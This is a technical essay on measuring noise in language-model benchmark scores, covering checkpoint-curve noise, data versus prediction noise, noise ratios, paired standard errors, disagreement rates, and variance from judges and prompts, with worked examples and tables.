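Twenty checkpoints reached 95% for 27 of the 36 benchmarks and averages in their table, and they call that number adequate. The test is too favourable for two reasons. Each subset of 20 makes up two thirds of the 30 checkpoints it is compared to, so the two are bound to agree. If the noise were independent, the standard deviation of 20 new checkpoints would come within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 49 checkpoints. The subsets were also random rather than consecutive, so they cover nearly the same climb as the full set. Both standard deviations therefore include the same trend, and the test can't detect it.

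The poor result for MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, is probably due to a single outlying score. With five checkpoints, only 83% of subsets met even the loose condition of being within one σ. That is 25/30, the chance that five checkpoints drawn from 30 miss one particular checkpoint. A single outlier would produce this pattern because subsets without it would have far too little spread, and subsets with it would have more than twice the spread of the full set. The relative noise also suggests an outlier, since it is 2.3% for this model on MMLU, compared with 1.0%, 0.6% and 1.2% for the models with 1.5, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

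One bad score can dominate a noise estimate. If 29 checkpoints score exactly 60% and one scores 55%, the standard deviation is 0.91 points and the successive-difference estimate is 0.93. Hoel's version gives 0.31 because it does not square the differences. None of these numbers describes the curve well. It is better to plot the scores first, evaluate the outlying checkpoint again, and find out whether the model or the evaluation failed.

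Pooling several models can make the noise estimate more precise without using more checkpoints from each run. In their experiments with small models, Heineman and colleagues averaged the noise of the last five checkpoints over 25 models, which uses 125 scores. If the models are equally noisy and the scores are independent, pooling reduces the typical error of the estimate from about 35% to about 7%. Averaging the variances and then taking the square root is better than averaging the standard deviations, because a standard deviation from five scores is about 6% too low on average. Short windows also include little of the climb in scores, so a developer with several similar runs can pool them to gain precision with less distortion from the trend than a longer window would cause.

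### Spacing and the learning rate

A noise estimate also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Heineman and colleagues used checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart for the OLMo 2 models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, saved theirs every 12.5 billion tokens and argue that the noise at that spacing is effectively independent, because correlation along a training run decays exponentially. They take this from theory and do not measure it. The theory concerns randomness in the weights and may not apply to a slow change in, say, answer format.

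Measuring checkpoint spacing in tokens can also mislead. With batches of 16 million tokens, 12.5 billion tokens take only about 780 steps, while LilMoo took 5,000 steps for 10.5 billion. Two curves with nearly the same spacing in tokens can therefore differ more than sixfold in the number of weight updates between checkpoints. A paper that reports curve noise should give the spacing in both tokens and steps.

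The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters at least as much. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and this "decay" affects a noise estimate in two opposite ways.

Scores may climb steeply when learning-rate decay begins. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese and English models, describes three branches split off from the training of the 8-billion-parameter model, with the learning rate lowered in each. Scores rose rapidly in all three. They rose sharply again when decay began in the next phase of training, especially on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A plain standard deviation over a window that includes such a rise would mostly measure the rise rather than the noise.

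Later in the decay, the weights hardly move. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured this in diffusion models, which are used mainly to generate images. Over 20 consecutive checkpoints after decay, the variance of the weights was about 0.01% of its value at a constant learning rate, which means a standard deviation about a hundred times smaller. Two studies of training also fit the idea that decay removes noise:

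- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that decay generally lowered the loss more in runs with a larger learning rate or smaller batches, which are noisier.
- *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging the weights of several checkpoints helps during training but gains little once the learning rate has fallen to zero.

If language models behave in the same way, neighbouring checkpoints late in the decay are almost the same model. Their scores would differ mainly through random sampling, and on a test without sampling the curve would be nearly flat. A flat curve wouldn't show that a second run would reach the same score, because decay stops each run near where it already is and doesn't make runs with different seeds converge on the same answers.

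The closest evidence on repeated runs comes from *Straight to Zero* (2025), which trained models with 111 million parameters five times each at several learning rates and amounts of decay. The final loss, averaged over 1.1 billion tokens of text, varied very little between runs, except at the highest constant learning rate, where training sometimes became unstable. Two models with the same loss can still answer questions differently, so this result doesn't show how closely the runs would agree on a few hundred right-or-wrong questions.

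A search found no direct measurements of benchmark noise before and after decay. Without them, it is safer to estimate the noise separately for each phase, and to use the variation in a stable stretch at the end of a run as an error bar only for nearby checkpoints.

### The noise in a difference

Curve noise describes the score of one checkpoint. A comparison of two single checkpoints, one from each of two runs, contains the noise of both. If the two are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the difference is

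√(σ² + σ²) = √2 × σ.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) illustrates how unreliable such differences can be. It compared models that had first trained on artificial sequences of brackets with models that had not, in 12 combinations of model size and training data. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the difference at the last checkpoint, step 10,000, had the opposite sign to the average difference over six checkpoints in half of the combinations. In one case a gain of 2.93 points became a loss of 0.28. Some of these reversals could be real, since the benefit may have changed between steps 5,000 and 10,000, but a developer who had looked only at the last checkpoint would not have known about them.

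The factor of √2 is easy to apply twice by mistake, because the mean squared successive difference, before halving, already describes a difference between two checkpoints. In the invented series, its square root is 0.91 points, which is √2 times the noise estimate of 0.65, up to rounding. If the curve noise is 0.6 points, the standard deviation of a difference is 0.85 points, and a gap between two single checkpoints has to exceed about 1.7 points, or two standard deviations, before curve noise alone becomes an unlikely explanation.

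## The noise a training curve cannot show, and when it can be ignored

The estimates above don't include data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. A gap between two models can therefore be too large for curve noise to explain and still be due to chance. For example, if a test happens to contain many questions that suit model B, B may score higher at every checkpoint and then score lower on another test of the same kind. Wang concludes that using a training curve to estimate the noise in a comparison is invalid in theory, but valid in practice when prediction noise dominates data noise.

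### Luck that lasts from one checkpoint to the next

To see why the inference fails in theory, split the score at checkpoint t into three parts:

Sₜ = θₜ + qₜ + eₜ.

Here θ is the score the model would average over the whole population of questions, and e is the prediction noise. The middle term, q, is the luck of the draw: how much better the model does on these particular questions than on the population. A model that finds the chosen questions easy at one checkpoint will usually find them easy at the next, so q hardly changes over a short stretch of training. The change in score between neighbouring checkpoints is then almost exactly

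(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) + (eₜ₊₁ − eₜ),

and q has dropped out. Fitting a trend line doesn't help, because q raises or lowers the whole curve and the line simply moves with it. More checkpoints or a different spacing won't bring it back either.

In the extreme case, models A and B have converged, and each gives the same answers at every checkpoint. Their curves are flat lines at 50 and 52, so the curve noise is zero. B leads at every checkpoint, but the later checkpoints add no evidence because they repeat the same answers. The random choice of 100 questions is often enough to put one of two equally able models two points ahead, and that model stays ahead if the answers never change. A long lead is therefore good evidence against prediction noise but no evidence against data noise. In Wang's terms, separated curves are necessary for a reliable result but not sufficient.

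One way to estimate data noise from the answers to individual questions is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test of the same size at random from the existing questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. Wang applies it to two training runs, A and B, that start from the same checkpoint and are evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. B is ahead throughout the original curves. When the bootstrap redraws the questions separately for each run, A wins on many of the redraws, and B's lead looks meaningless. When both runs are scored on the same redrawn questions, B's lead holds up much better, because most of the luck in the draw affects A and B alike.

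### The noise ratio

How much the missing part matters depends on its size relative to the part the curve does contain. For a given pair of models, let the noise ratio r be the paired data standard error divided by the paired prediction standard error. The rule below is a derivation from the law of total variance, not a measured result. Since the two variances add,

total variance = prediction variance + data variance = prediction variance × (1 + r²),

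and taking the square root gives

total standard error = prediction standard error × √(1 + r²).

An error bar based on prediction noise alone needs to be multiplied by √(1 + r²). A developer who skips this correction and calls a gap significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors expects a false positive 5% of the time when the models are equally good. The last column of the table gives the actual false positive rate.

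| Noise ratio r | Correction factor | Part of the error bar missing | Actual rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.01 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 1/2 | 1.12 | 11% | 8% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 29% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 55% | 38% |

Because r is squared, a small ratio barely changes the error bar. The correct error bar is less than 10% larger than the uncorrected one as long as r stays below about 0.46. A noise estimate from 20 checkpoints is typically off by about 16%, so at a ratio of 0.5, leaving out the data noise matters less than having so few checkpoints. At a ratio of 2, the developer would call more than a third of the gaps between equally good models significant, and adding checkpoints would not reduce that share.

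For the true-or-false test from the beginning, we can work out r from what we already have. The table of right and wrong answers gave the difference between A and B a variance of 12 in squared points, which is the total. Each training curve had a noise of one point, so prediction noise contributes 1 + 1 = 2. That leaves 10 for data noise, and

r = √(10/2) = 2.2.

Multiplying the curve-based standard error of 1.4 points by the correction factor of √6, or about 2.4, gives the 3.5 points of the paired comparison, so the one-point wobble was a poor guide to the noise for this pair.

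This subtraction can give a negative number if answers tend to move together. Curve noise comes from whole scores and includes shared shifts, which the question-by-question variance misses, so the curve-based part may be larger than the supposed total. Multiplying by √(1 + r²) also goes wrong in that case, because it enlarges the shared shift along with everything else. When a curve is noisier than its individual answers can explain, it is safer to add the data variance to the curve variance. Suppose the question-level prediction noise and the data noise in a difference are both one point, so r is 1, but the two curves together give a noise of two points. Multiplying gives 2.8 points, while adding the variances gives √(4 + 1), or 2.2 points.

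### Ratios on real benchmarks

Wang puts the data standard error on SWE-bench Verified at about a sixth of the prediction standard error for the two runs that started from one checkpoint. Wang's online tables of training-curve data, which list 150 models for each benchmark, allow the same calculation for typical pairs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a related set of 731 tasks. The paper also gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about a thousand times.

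| Comparison | Noise ratio r | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, two runs from one checkpoint | about 1/6 | 1.01 |
| SWE-bench Verified, typical pair in the training-curve data | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| SWE-bench Pro, typical pair in the training-curve data | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| HumanEval, typical pair of models | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.03 to 1.15 |
| MATH500, different final models | usually below 1/2 | below 1.12 |
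| SWE-bench Verified, the score of a single model | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The second, third, fourth and last rows are calculated from Wang's rounded standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the paired total is 1.9 points and the data part is 0.22, which leaves 1.89 for prediction noise. The HumanEval figures are upper limits because the error that remains after averaging still contains a little prediction noise.

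The condition holds in every paired row and fails in the last row. A single model's score on SWE-bench Verified has a total standard error of 2.2 points, which combines 1.8 points of data noise with about 1.3 points of prediction noise. The same training curve can therefore give nearly the right error bar for the gap between two runs but one that is far too small for either run's score. A developer could be fairly sure that B fixes more bugs than A and still not know, to within several points, what percentage of similar bugs B would fix.

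Pairing the two models on the same questions reduces the data noise in their difference to 0.22 points. If the questions were drawn independently for each model, it would be √2 × 1.8, or 2.5 points. For a reduction this large, the two models' chances of success must have a correlation of about 0.99 across questions. Pairing does not reduce prediction noise, so nearly all the remaining noise is prediction noise.

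Wang notes that SWE-bench questions come in clusters, which works against this result and calls for a correction that the tables leave out. Several bugs may come from the same software project, and a sample that happens to favour one project brings in all its bugs together, so the 500 tasks are equivalent to fewer than 500 independent ones. But clustering would have to multiply the data variance by nine to raise a ratio of 1/6 to 1/2, and even then the error bar would be only 11% too small.

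### The same total at two temperatures

These ratios are specific to the pair of models and how they were tested. On CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models work out what short programs do, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Across benchmarks, Wang finds that prediction noise tends to exceed data noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the more usual range.

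The CRUXEval result suggests that how noisy a curve looks can be a poor guide to the uncertainty in a comparison. Suppose the total standard error of a difference is 2 points at both temperatures, and that lowering the temperature raises r from 1/2 to 2. The prediction noise then falls from 1.8 points to 0.9. If the movement between checkpoints falls in proportion, the curve looks half as noisy, but the uncertainty in the comparison hasn't changed. Miller's warning against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores also applies to training curves.

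The effect is probably weaker in practice, for two reasons. First, Wang finds that when models write out their reasoning before answering, prediction noise remains the larger part of the noise even at the low temperature. Second, a training curve includes the effect of changing weights, which a lower temperature doesn't remove and may increase on borderline questions. Wang guesses that a low temperature would not reduce prediction noise while a model is training, but has not tested this.

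Software can change the ratio by accident. Wang found that Llama models run through vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gave more repeatable answers than expected and so had more data noise than other models, probably because of faulty settings. A developer with such a setup would see an unusually smooth curve and might mistake it for a good sign. Testing one checkpoint twice and comparing the individual answers would reveal the problem. If nearly all the answers match on a test where the model should be sampling, the settings may be wrong.

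### Averaging makes the curve a worse guide

The usual remedy for a noisy curve is to average several answers to each question, which reduces only the prediction noise. With K answers, the ratio of the standard errors therefore rises from r to

data standard error / (prediction standard error / √K) = r√K,

and the correction factor becomes √(1 + Kr²). The table works this out for a pair with r = 1/6, a prediction noise of 3 points and a data noise of 0.5.

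| Answers per question (K) | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total noise | Ratio r√K | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 points | 0.50 points | 3.04 points | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.34 points | 0.50 points | 1.43 points | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| 36 | 0.50 points | 0.50 points | 0.71 points | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 144 | 0.25 points | 0.50 points | 0.56 points | 2.00 | 2.24 |

Averaging more answers always helps the comparison, since the total noise falls in every row, but it also makes the curve a less reliable measure of that total. With five answers, the error bar from the curve is only 6% too small, which hardly matters. With 36 answers, the two kinds of noise are equal, and someone relying on the curve would think the noise had fallen to a sixth of its old value when it had fallen to a bit less than a quarter. Wang also uses 36 answers to show that averaging lets a researcher detect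 effects about 0.24 times as large as before. The correct error bar for that case has to come from the question-level results.

The condition fails much sooner when the starting ratio is higher. Gkountouras and colleagues averaged 32 answers per question on competition problems, and their repeated runs had a standard deviation of about a point or less. If r were 1/2 for a single answer, averaging 32 answers would raise it to 2.8, and the correct error bar would be three times as wide as one computed from the repeated runs.

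Averaging over checkpoints has the same effect. In the most sensitive version of the SWE-bench analysis, Wang averages each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which corresponds to the row for K = 5 if the noise at those checkpoints is independent. A moving average over a training curve does this too, and many plotting tools add one by default. Smoothing a curve therefore makes its remaining wobble a worse guide to the uncertainty of a comparison.

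*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 second-language teaching tasks with graded answers, averages three runs of each task. Differences between tasks make up 85–92% of the variance in a model's overall score, so an error bar based only on the variation between runs would be too small by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5. These figures are for single models and don't directly measure r for a pair. Undoing the averaging gives a single-model ratio of about 1.4 to 2 for one run, similar to the 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified.

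### Measuring the ratio from a few answers

The L2-Bench percentages may be slightly too high, for a reason that matters to anyone who wants to measure r. With only a few answers to a question we don't know the model's expected score on it, and the average of K answers still contains some prediction noise:

variance of the averages across questions = data variance + prediction variance / K.

Wang therefore subtracts the last term. For a pair of models, the calculation has four steps:

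1. Average each model's answers to each question, take the difference between the two averages, and calculate the variance of these differences across questions.
2. For each question, calculate the variance of each model's repeated answers, dividing by K − 1 and not by K. Average over questions, then add the two models together. This is the prediction variance of the difference.
3. Subtract the prediction variance divided by K from the result of the first step. This leaves the data variance.
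4. Divide the data variance by the prediction variance and take the square root to get r.

Skipping the third step is easy and can ruin the estimate. Suppose a pair has r = 1/6, so that the prediction variance is 36 times the data variance, and each model answers every question five times. The first step then gives 1 + 36/5 = 8.2 times the data variance, and without the subtraction we would calculate r as 0.48. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimates had errors of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because the estimate stays too high by the same amount on average.

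Estimating the ratio r requires at least two answers per question, and a ratio as small as 1/6 is hard to estimate precisely from so few because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. A rough estimate is enough for an evaluation that uses a single answer per question, since the correction factor is 1.005 if r is 0.1 and only 1.04 if r is 0.3. The exact value matters only when the developer averages many answers per question, and those answers can then be used to estimate r more precisely.

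### When only these questions matter

All of this assumes that we care about questions outside the test. One could object that we often don't, because every model is tested on the same questions and whichever scores higher has done better. Data noise would then be irrelevant to the comparison.

The objection is right for some uses. Besides the driving-theory test with its published questions, Wang mentions important problems such as P versus NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Someone who wants that problem solved doesn't care how the model would do on others from the same population. Similarly, a company that will use a model on a fixed list of 200 forms cares only about those forms. NIST also shows that in such cases the ordinary standard error gives confidence intervals that are too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself, because it includes uncertainty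 from sampling the questions even though they are fixed.

In such a case the noise ratio drops out, and all of the error is prediction noise. Curve noise may still be the wrong measure of it. If the company has already chosen a checkpoint, the weights are fixed, and the relevant noise is the variation between repeated tests of that checkpoint. Curve noise also includes the effect of weight changes, so it would make the error bar too large.

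Wang replies that on most evaluations we care about the underlying ability, not the specific questions. This is surely true of the comparisons that training curves are mostly used for. The 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified already have public fixes, so a developer who picks recipe B over recipe A because of a two-point lead is betting that B will also fix more of the bugs that users bring to it. That bet can fail because the lead may depend on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. NIST lets evaluators choose whether to measure the ability or performance on the specific questions, but asks them to state their choice, which would prevent many disagreements about error bars.

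### Prompts and judges

Every checkpoint on a training curve usually gets the same questions and the same instructions, in the same wording, and the same software extracts the answers. When the answers are too open-ended for an answer key, the same "judge", another language model, grades them all. A different choice of any of these could have changed the scores. Wang counts the effects of prompt formatting and answer extraction as prediction noise, so in this wider sense there is also some prediction noise that a curve does not show.

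Running the same judge again and switching to another judge introduce different kinds of variation. The first kind does appear in a training curve, because the judge grades every checkpoint afresh. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measured it for a fixed panel of three judges. Collecting new responses from the tested models produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as having the panel regrade the same responses. These ratios are rough because they rest on three sets of responses per model, but they suggest that a panel's inconsistency adds less noise than variation in the models' responses.

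Switching judges can have a much larger effect. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) broke down the variance of the average score on part of AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the judging prompt. The table shows the sources of variance alongside those from a similar analysis of MMLU, which is graded with an answer key instead of a judge.

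| Source of variance in the average score | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% | no judge |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% | no judge |
| Prompt wording affecting judges differently | 12.4% | no judge |
| Differences between items in the same category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% on its own | 2.7% for all prompt effects together |

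On the safety benchmark, the three rows that involve judges account for 73% of the variance. Repeating the same calls accounts for less than half a percent, and this is the only variance in the table that repeated tests of a checkpoint would reveal. On MMLU, the wording of the prompt mattered far less, although average accuracy still ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

A larger test doesn't reduce the error from using one judge or one prompt. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows, because the intervals shrink around a score that is off by a fixed amount. A ratio r measured with one prompt and one judge also leaves out this error, since it compares only the noise from the questions with the noise from the answers.

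Messing's percentages are for average scores, and a comparison of two models should be less affected. A judge that is equally strict with both models lowers both scores without changing the gap, just as a hard set of questions does. But a judge that favours one model does change the gap. If the judge prefers long answers and recipe B makes answers longer, B will be ahead at every checkpoint, and its lead will be as steady as a real improvement. The percentages combine favouritism with general strictness, so we can't use them to work out how much error would remain in a gap between two checkpoints.

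Developers can check for this noise cheaply by regrading saved answers from a few checkpoints with a second judge, and by separately testing those checkpoints with a reworded prompt. Messing recommends a small pilot like this before deciding where to spend the evaluation budget. For the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the usual single pass. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single pass.

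### Scores that are not right or wrong

The measured ratios for pairs all come from tests that mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and Wang's finding that prediction noise usually dominates covers only this kind of scoring. The law of total variance and the correction factor hold for any numerical score, but r may be very different when a judge awards marks out of ten or when the score is a probability.

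Probabilities need particular caution because developers use them to get smoother curves. In Heineman and colleagues' results on BoolQ, they made the differences between models much larger relative to the checkpoint noise, but the questions are still only some of those the test could have contained. Suppose switching from accuracy to probability made the prediction noise ten times smaller relative to the data noise. A pair's ratio of data noise to prediction noise would then rise from 1/6 to 1.7, and an error bar taken from the much smoother curve would be only about half as wide as it should be.

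## From neighbouring checkpoints to unrelated models

The noise between neighbouring checkpoints can stand in for the noise between two unrelated models if the models are about equally accurate, sample their answers at an ordinary temperature and are marked right or wrong on each answer. Nearly all of the noise in the difference between two models' scores is determined by how often the models disagree. Neighbouring checkpoints are therefore a poor substitute when a model always gives the same answer to the same question, as on many multiple-choice tests, because they then agree on nearly everything while unrelated models still disagree on many questions.

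### Counting disagreements

Suppose models A and B each answer the same N questions once. Let b be the share of questions that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right. The difference A − B on a single question is 1 for the first group, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. Its average is b − c and the average of its square is b + c, so its variance is

Var[A − B] = (b + c) − (b − c)².

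The sum b + c is the disagreement rate, d. If the models are equally accurate, b equals c and the last term vanishes, which leaves

SE = √( d / N ).

A small gap hardly changes this. For the models that scored 50 and 52 on 100 questions, d is 0.12 and the squared gap is 0.0004. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the variance. If two models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin flip, and more flips produce a larger spread in the score difference.

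For two models that each score 50% on 500 questions, the noise depends heavily on d.

| Relation between the answers | Disagreements | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models disagree on 10% of questions | 50 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Wang's rule, d = p(1 − p) | 125 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| The answers are independent, d = 2p(1 − p) | 250 | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |

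The first row is typical of a model and its compressed copy, according to Kübler and colleagues. The middle row uses a rule of thumb that Wang found by comparing large numbers of models, which is that the difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score. The last row describes models whose successes are independent of each other.

### Measuring every pair

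It isn't obvious that one rule could cover all pairs. Wang points out that some leaderboards have compared every model with a fixed reference model. If two models agree on almost every question but both differ greatly from the reference, each gets a wide error bar, even though we could measure the gap between them precisely. So in general, a paired comparison has no single error bar per model or per benchmark.

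Wang's all-pairs method calculates the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark and plots it against accuracy. The plots leave out pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors, since it is already clear which of those models is better. The total noise lies close to a single curve on both SWE-bench Verified, where the data come from a public leaderboard with one answer per question, and MATH500, where there are about a thousand answers per question. Pairs like B and B′ were very rare.

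An earlier project, *Eval-Arena*, compared thousands of pairs of models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it lists the smallest gap between two models that was significant and the largest that was not. Dividing these gaps by 1.96 gives a rough range for the standard error. Squaring both ends of that range and multiplying by N gives a range for the disagreement rate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap | Standard error | Disagreement rate |
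|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 2.3 points | 2.6 points | 1.2–1.3 points | 16–21% |
| CRUXEval (output) | 800 | 2.6 points | 3.1 points | 1.3–1.6 points | 14–20% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.5 points | 2.6 points | 0.8–1.3 points | 8–23% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.20–0.26 points | 4–7% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 points | 9.8 points | 2.5–5.0 points | 10–41% |
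| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points | 0.41–0.46 points | 23–30% |

On ARC Challenge and MMLU the two gaps are nearly equal, so the choice of pair made little difference to the noise. On HumanEval they differ by a factor of two. Part of that difference comes from the small number of questions and part from accuracy, because two models that both score 90% can disagree on fewer questions than two that both score 50%.

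The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Eval Arena* page, adds that no model was strictly better than another of similar accuracy. Each failed some questions that the other got right, and any two such models disagreed on at least about 20 questions. No pair therefore had a result like ten wins and no losses, which would make a small gap convincing.

When the noise level is predictable, we can judge reported results without seeing the models' answers to each question. Suppose a paper gives two models' scores on HumanEval, both near 50%. Each score has a standard error of about √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points. The gap between the scores must be about 11 points to be significant if we treat them as independent, but only about 8 points under Wang's rule.

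### Why two models can look like two draws from one

To explain the rule, Wang assumes that two equally able models have the same chance of success, u, on any given question. The chance varies between questions but not between the two models. What remains is luck in the answers, and each model has its own. On one question the variance of the difference is

u(1 − u) + u(1 − u) = 2u(1 − u).

Running a single model twice gives exactly the same variance. Under this assumption, unrelated models differ no more than two draws from one model do, and the same holds for neighbouring checkpoints if training changed the model little between them. The substitution requires no other assumption, including any about how u is distributed across questions.

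Getting an actual number does require a distribution. Wang uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). For a model that scores p on average, Wang's choice is a = p and b = 1 − p, which gives the density

f(u) = u^(p − 1) × (1 − u)^(−p) / B(p, 1 − p),

where the function B(a, b) makes the total probability equal to 1. Averaging the variance over all questions gives

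2 ∫ u(1 − u) f(u) du = 2 × B(p + 1, 2 − p) / B(p, 1 − p) = p(1 − p).

The last step holds because B(p + 1, 2 − p) = [p(1 − p)/2] · B(p, 1 − p). Both models have the same u on every question, so their expected difference on each question is zero. There is therefore no data noise to add, and the result is Wang's rule.

This distribution is U-shaped. At an average score of 50%, about 41% of questions have a chance of success below 10% or above 90%, and relatively few are near 50%. Wang grouped real models of similar accuracy, calculated how often each group solved each question, and found that the distribution fit the results well. However, the sum a + b varied. It tended to be smaller for better models, whose questions divide more sharply into ones they nearly always solve and ones they nearly always fail.

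We can work out how much this matters. If a + b = s, the variance of u across questions is p(1 − p)/(s + 1), and the disagreement rate becomes

d = 2p(1 − p) × s / (s + 1).

| a + b | Chances of success across questions | Disagreement rate at 50% | Standard error, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | more sharply split than in Wang's model | 17% | 1.8 points |
| 1 | Wang's model | 25% | 2.2 points |
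| 2 | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 2.6 points |
| very large | 50% on every question | 50% | 3.2 points |

Halving or doubling a + b changes the standard error by less than a fifth. This may be why one rule works for so many benchmarks even though their questions differ so much in difficulty.

If the rule holds, a developer can get an error bar from the average score and the number of questions, without a training curve. The curve can then serve as a check. For sampled answers on 500 questions at a score of 50%, the predicted curve noise is 2.2/√2, or 1.6 points. If the curve is much noisier than that, many answers are probably changing together. A much smoother curve suggests that the model's answers hardly vary between attempts, in which case we can learn little from the curve about unrelated models.

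The curve's score also has to be close to the models' scores. At 90%, the rule gives a standard error of 1.3 points on the same 500 questions, so a curve around 50% would make the error bar for two 90% models about 1.7 times too wide. Multiplying the error bar by √(0.09/0.25), the square root of the ratio of the two values of p(1 − p), corrects for this.

### How alike are unrelated models?

No two models have exactly the same chance of answering correctly on every question. The paired data noise measures how much their chances differ, and is zero when they are identical. On MATH500, the noise ratio r for different finished models is usually below 1/2, so the difference between their scores is usually at most about 12% noisier than the difference between two draws with identical chances.

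The thousand answers per question also show that when the best model solves a problem about 90% of the time, even a much worse model occasionally solves it. Wang attributes this to developers training current models on similar data with similar methods, which gives models of equal overall ability similar strengths on individual questions. This pattern could change if developers' methods diverged.

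SWE-bench Verified allows a more direct comparison, because Wang has data from both the leaderboard and training curves. Leaderboard pairs scoring near 50% follow the curve that predicts a paired standard error of 2.2 points, while the typical value in the training-curve data is 1.9 points. Using 1.9 points for a leaderboard pair would make the error bar about 14% too small, which is less than the typical error of a noise estimate from 20 checkpoints.

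Most of that 14% may come from tasks that are too hard for every model in the training-curve data. Twenty percent of the tasks were solved by none of the 150 models. Wang suggests setting u to zero for such tasks and applying the Beta distribution to the others. If the average score is 50%, the models average 62.5% on the remaining tasks, and the disagreement rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.375, or 19%, instead of 25%. The table compares both versions with the measured noise.

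| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Beta model | Beta model with 20% unsolvable | Training-curve data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total noise in one score | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Data noise in one score | 1.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Prediction noise in one score | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Noise in the difference between two models | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |

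The assumed average of 50% was chosen to match the total noise in one score, so the first row does not test the model. In the other three rows, the adjusted version is within about 0.1 points of the data. An average of 40% would fit nearly as well. On SWE-bench Pro, where 39% of the tasks were not solved by any model, the plain rule gives about 1.6 points and the adjusted version gives 1.4. The measured value is 1.5.

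### Where the rule fails

Some failures affect only the formula p(1 − p), while others affect the substitution itself.

Guessing is an example of the first kind. Wang found that when models score near chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the noise is closer to the value for independent answers. A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance on every question, so two such models don't share easy or hard questions. On 500 questions the standard error is 2.7 points, while the rule predicts 1.9. Two guessing models still behave like two draws from one guessing model, so a training curve would give the right noise estimate if each checkpoint guessed independently.

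Real models don't always guess that way. The models that Madaan and colleagues trained scored about 26% on the standard form of MMLU, in which a model chooses a letter from A to D. If answers varied independently, the standard deviation between runs could not exceed 0.37 points on 14,042 questions, but it was 0.57. Perhaps each run tended to choose one particular letter, which would make thousands of answers change together between runs. When the models compared the probabilities of the answer texts, they scored 37%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points, below the limit of 0.41 for independent answers at that score.

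The formula may also fit distilled models, which learn from another model's output, less well. Wang found that their chances of success tend to be less sharply split than those of other models with the same score. This means a + b in the table above is larger, so we expect their scores to be noisier than the rule predicts.

The clearest outliers on SWE-bench Verified are two results near 30% from SWE-Fixer, a system for repairing software bugs. They are outliers because the system applied a deterministic filter instead of drawing another answer from the model. A filter leaves many of the underlying answers unchanged, so the noise in the two results isn't independent, which violates the rule's assumption. The same would apply to any pair of systems that reuse each other's answers.

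Low temperature affects the substitution. On CRUXEval, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the prediction noise but left the total noise between models about the same. This seems to contradict the idea that two models of equal ability have the same chance as each other of answering any given question correctly. If that were true and every chance were 0 or 1, the two models would never disagree.

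One way to reconcile the two is to treat the luck as fixed during training. Suppose that 60% of all models with a certain ability would answer a question correctly, but each model always gives the same answer. Two unrelated models then disagree on that question 48% of the time, just as they would if each sampled its answer. Because retesting either model shows no variation, this noise now counts as data noise. A training curve shows it only to the extent that training re-randomizes the answers between checkpoints.

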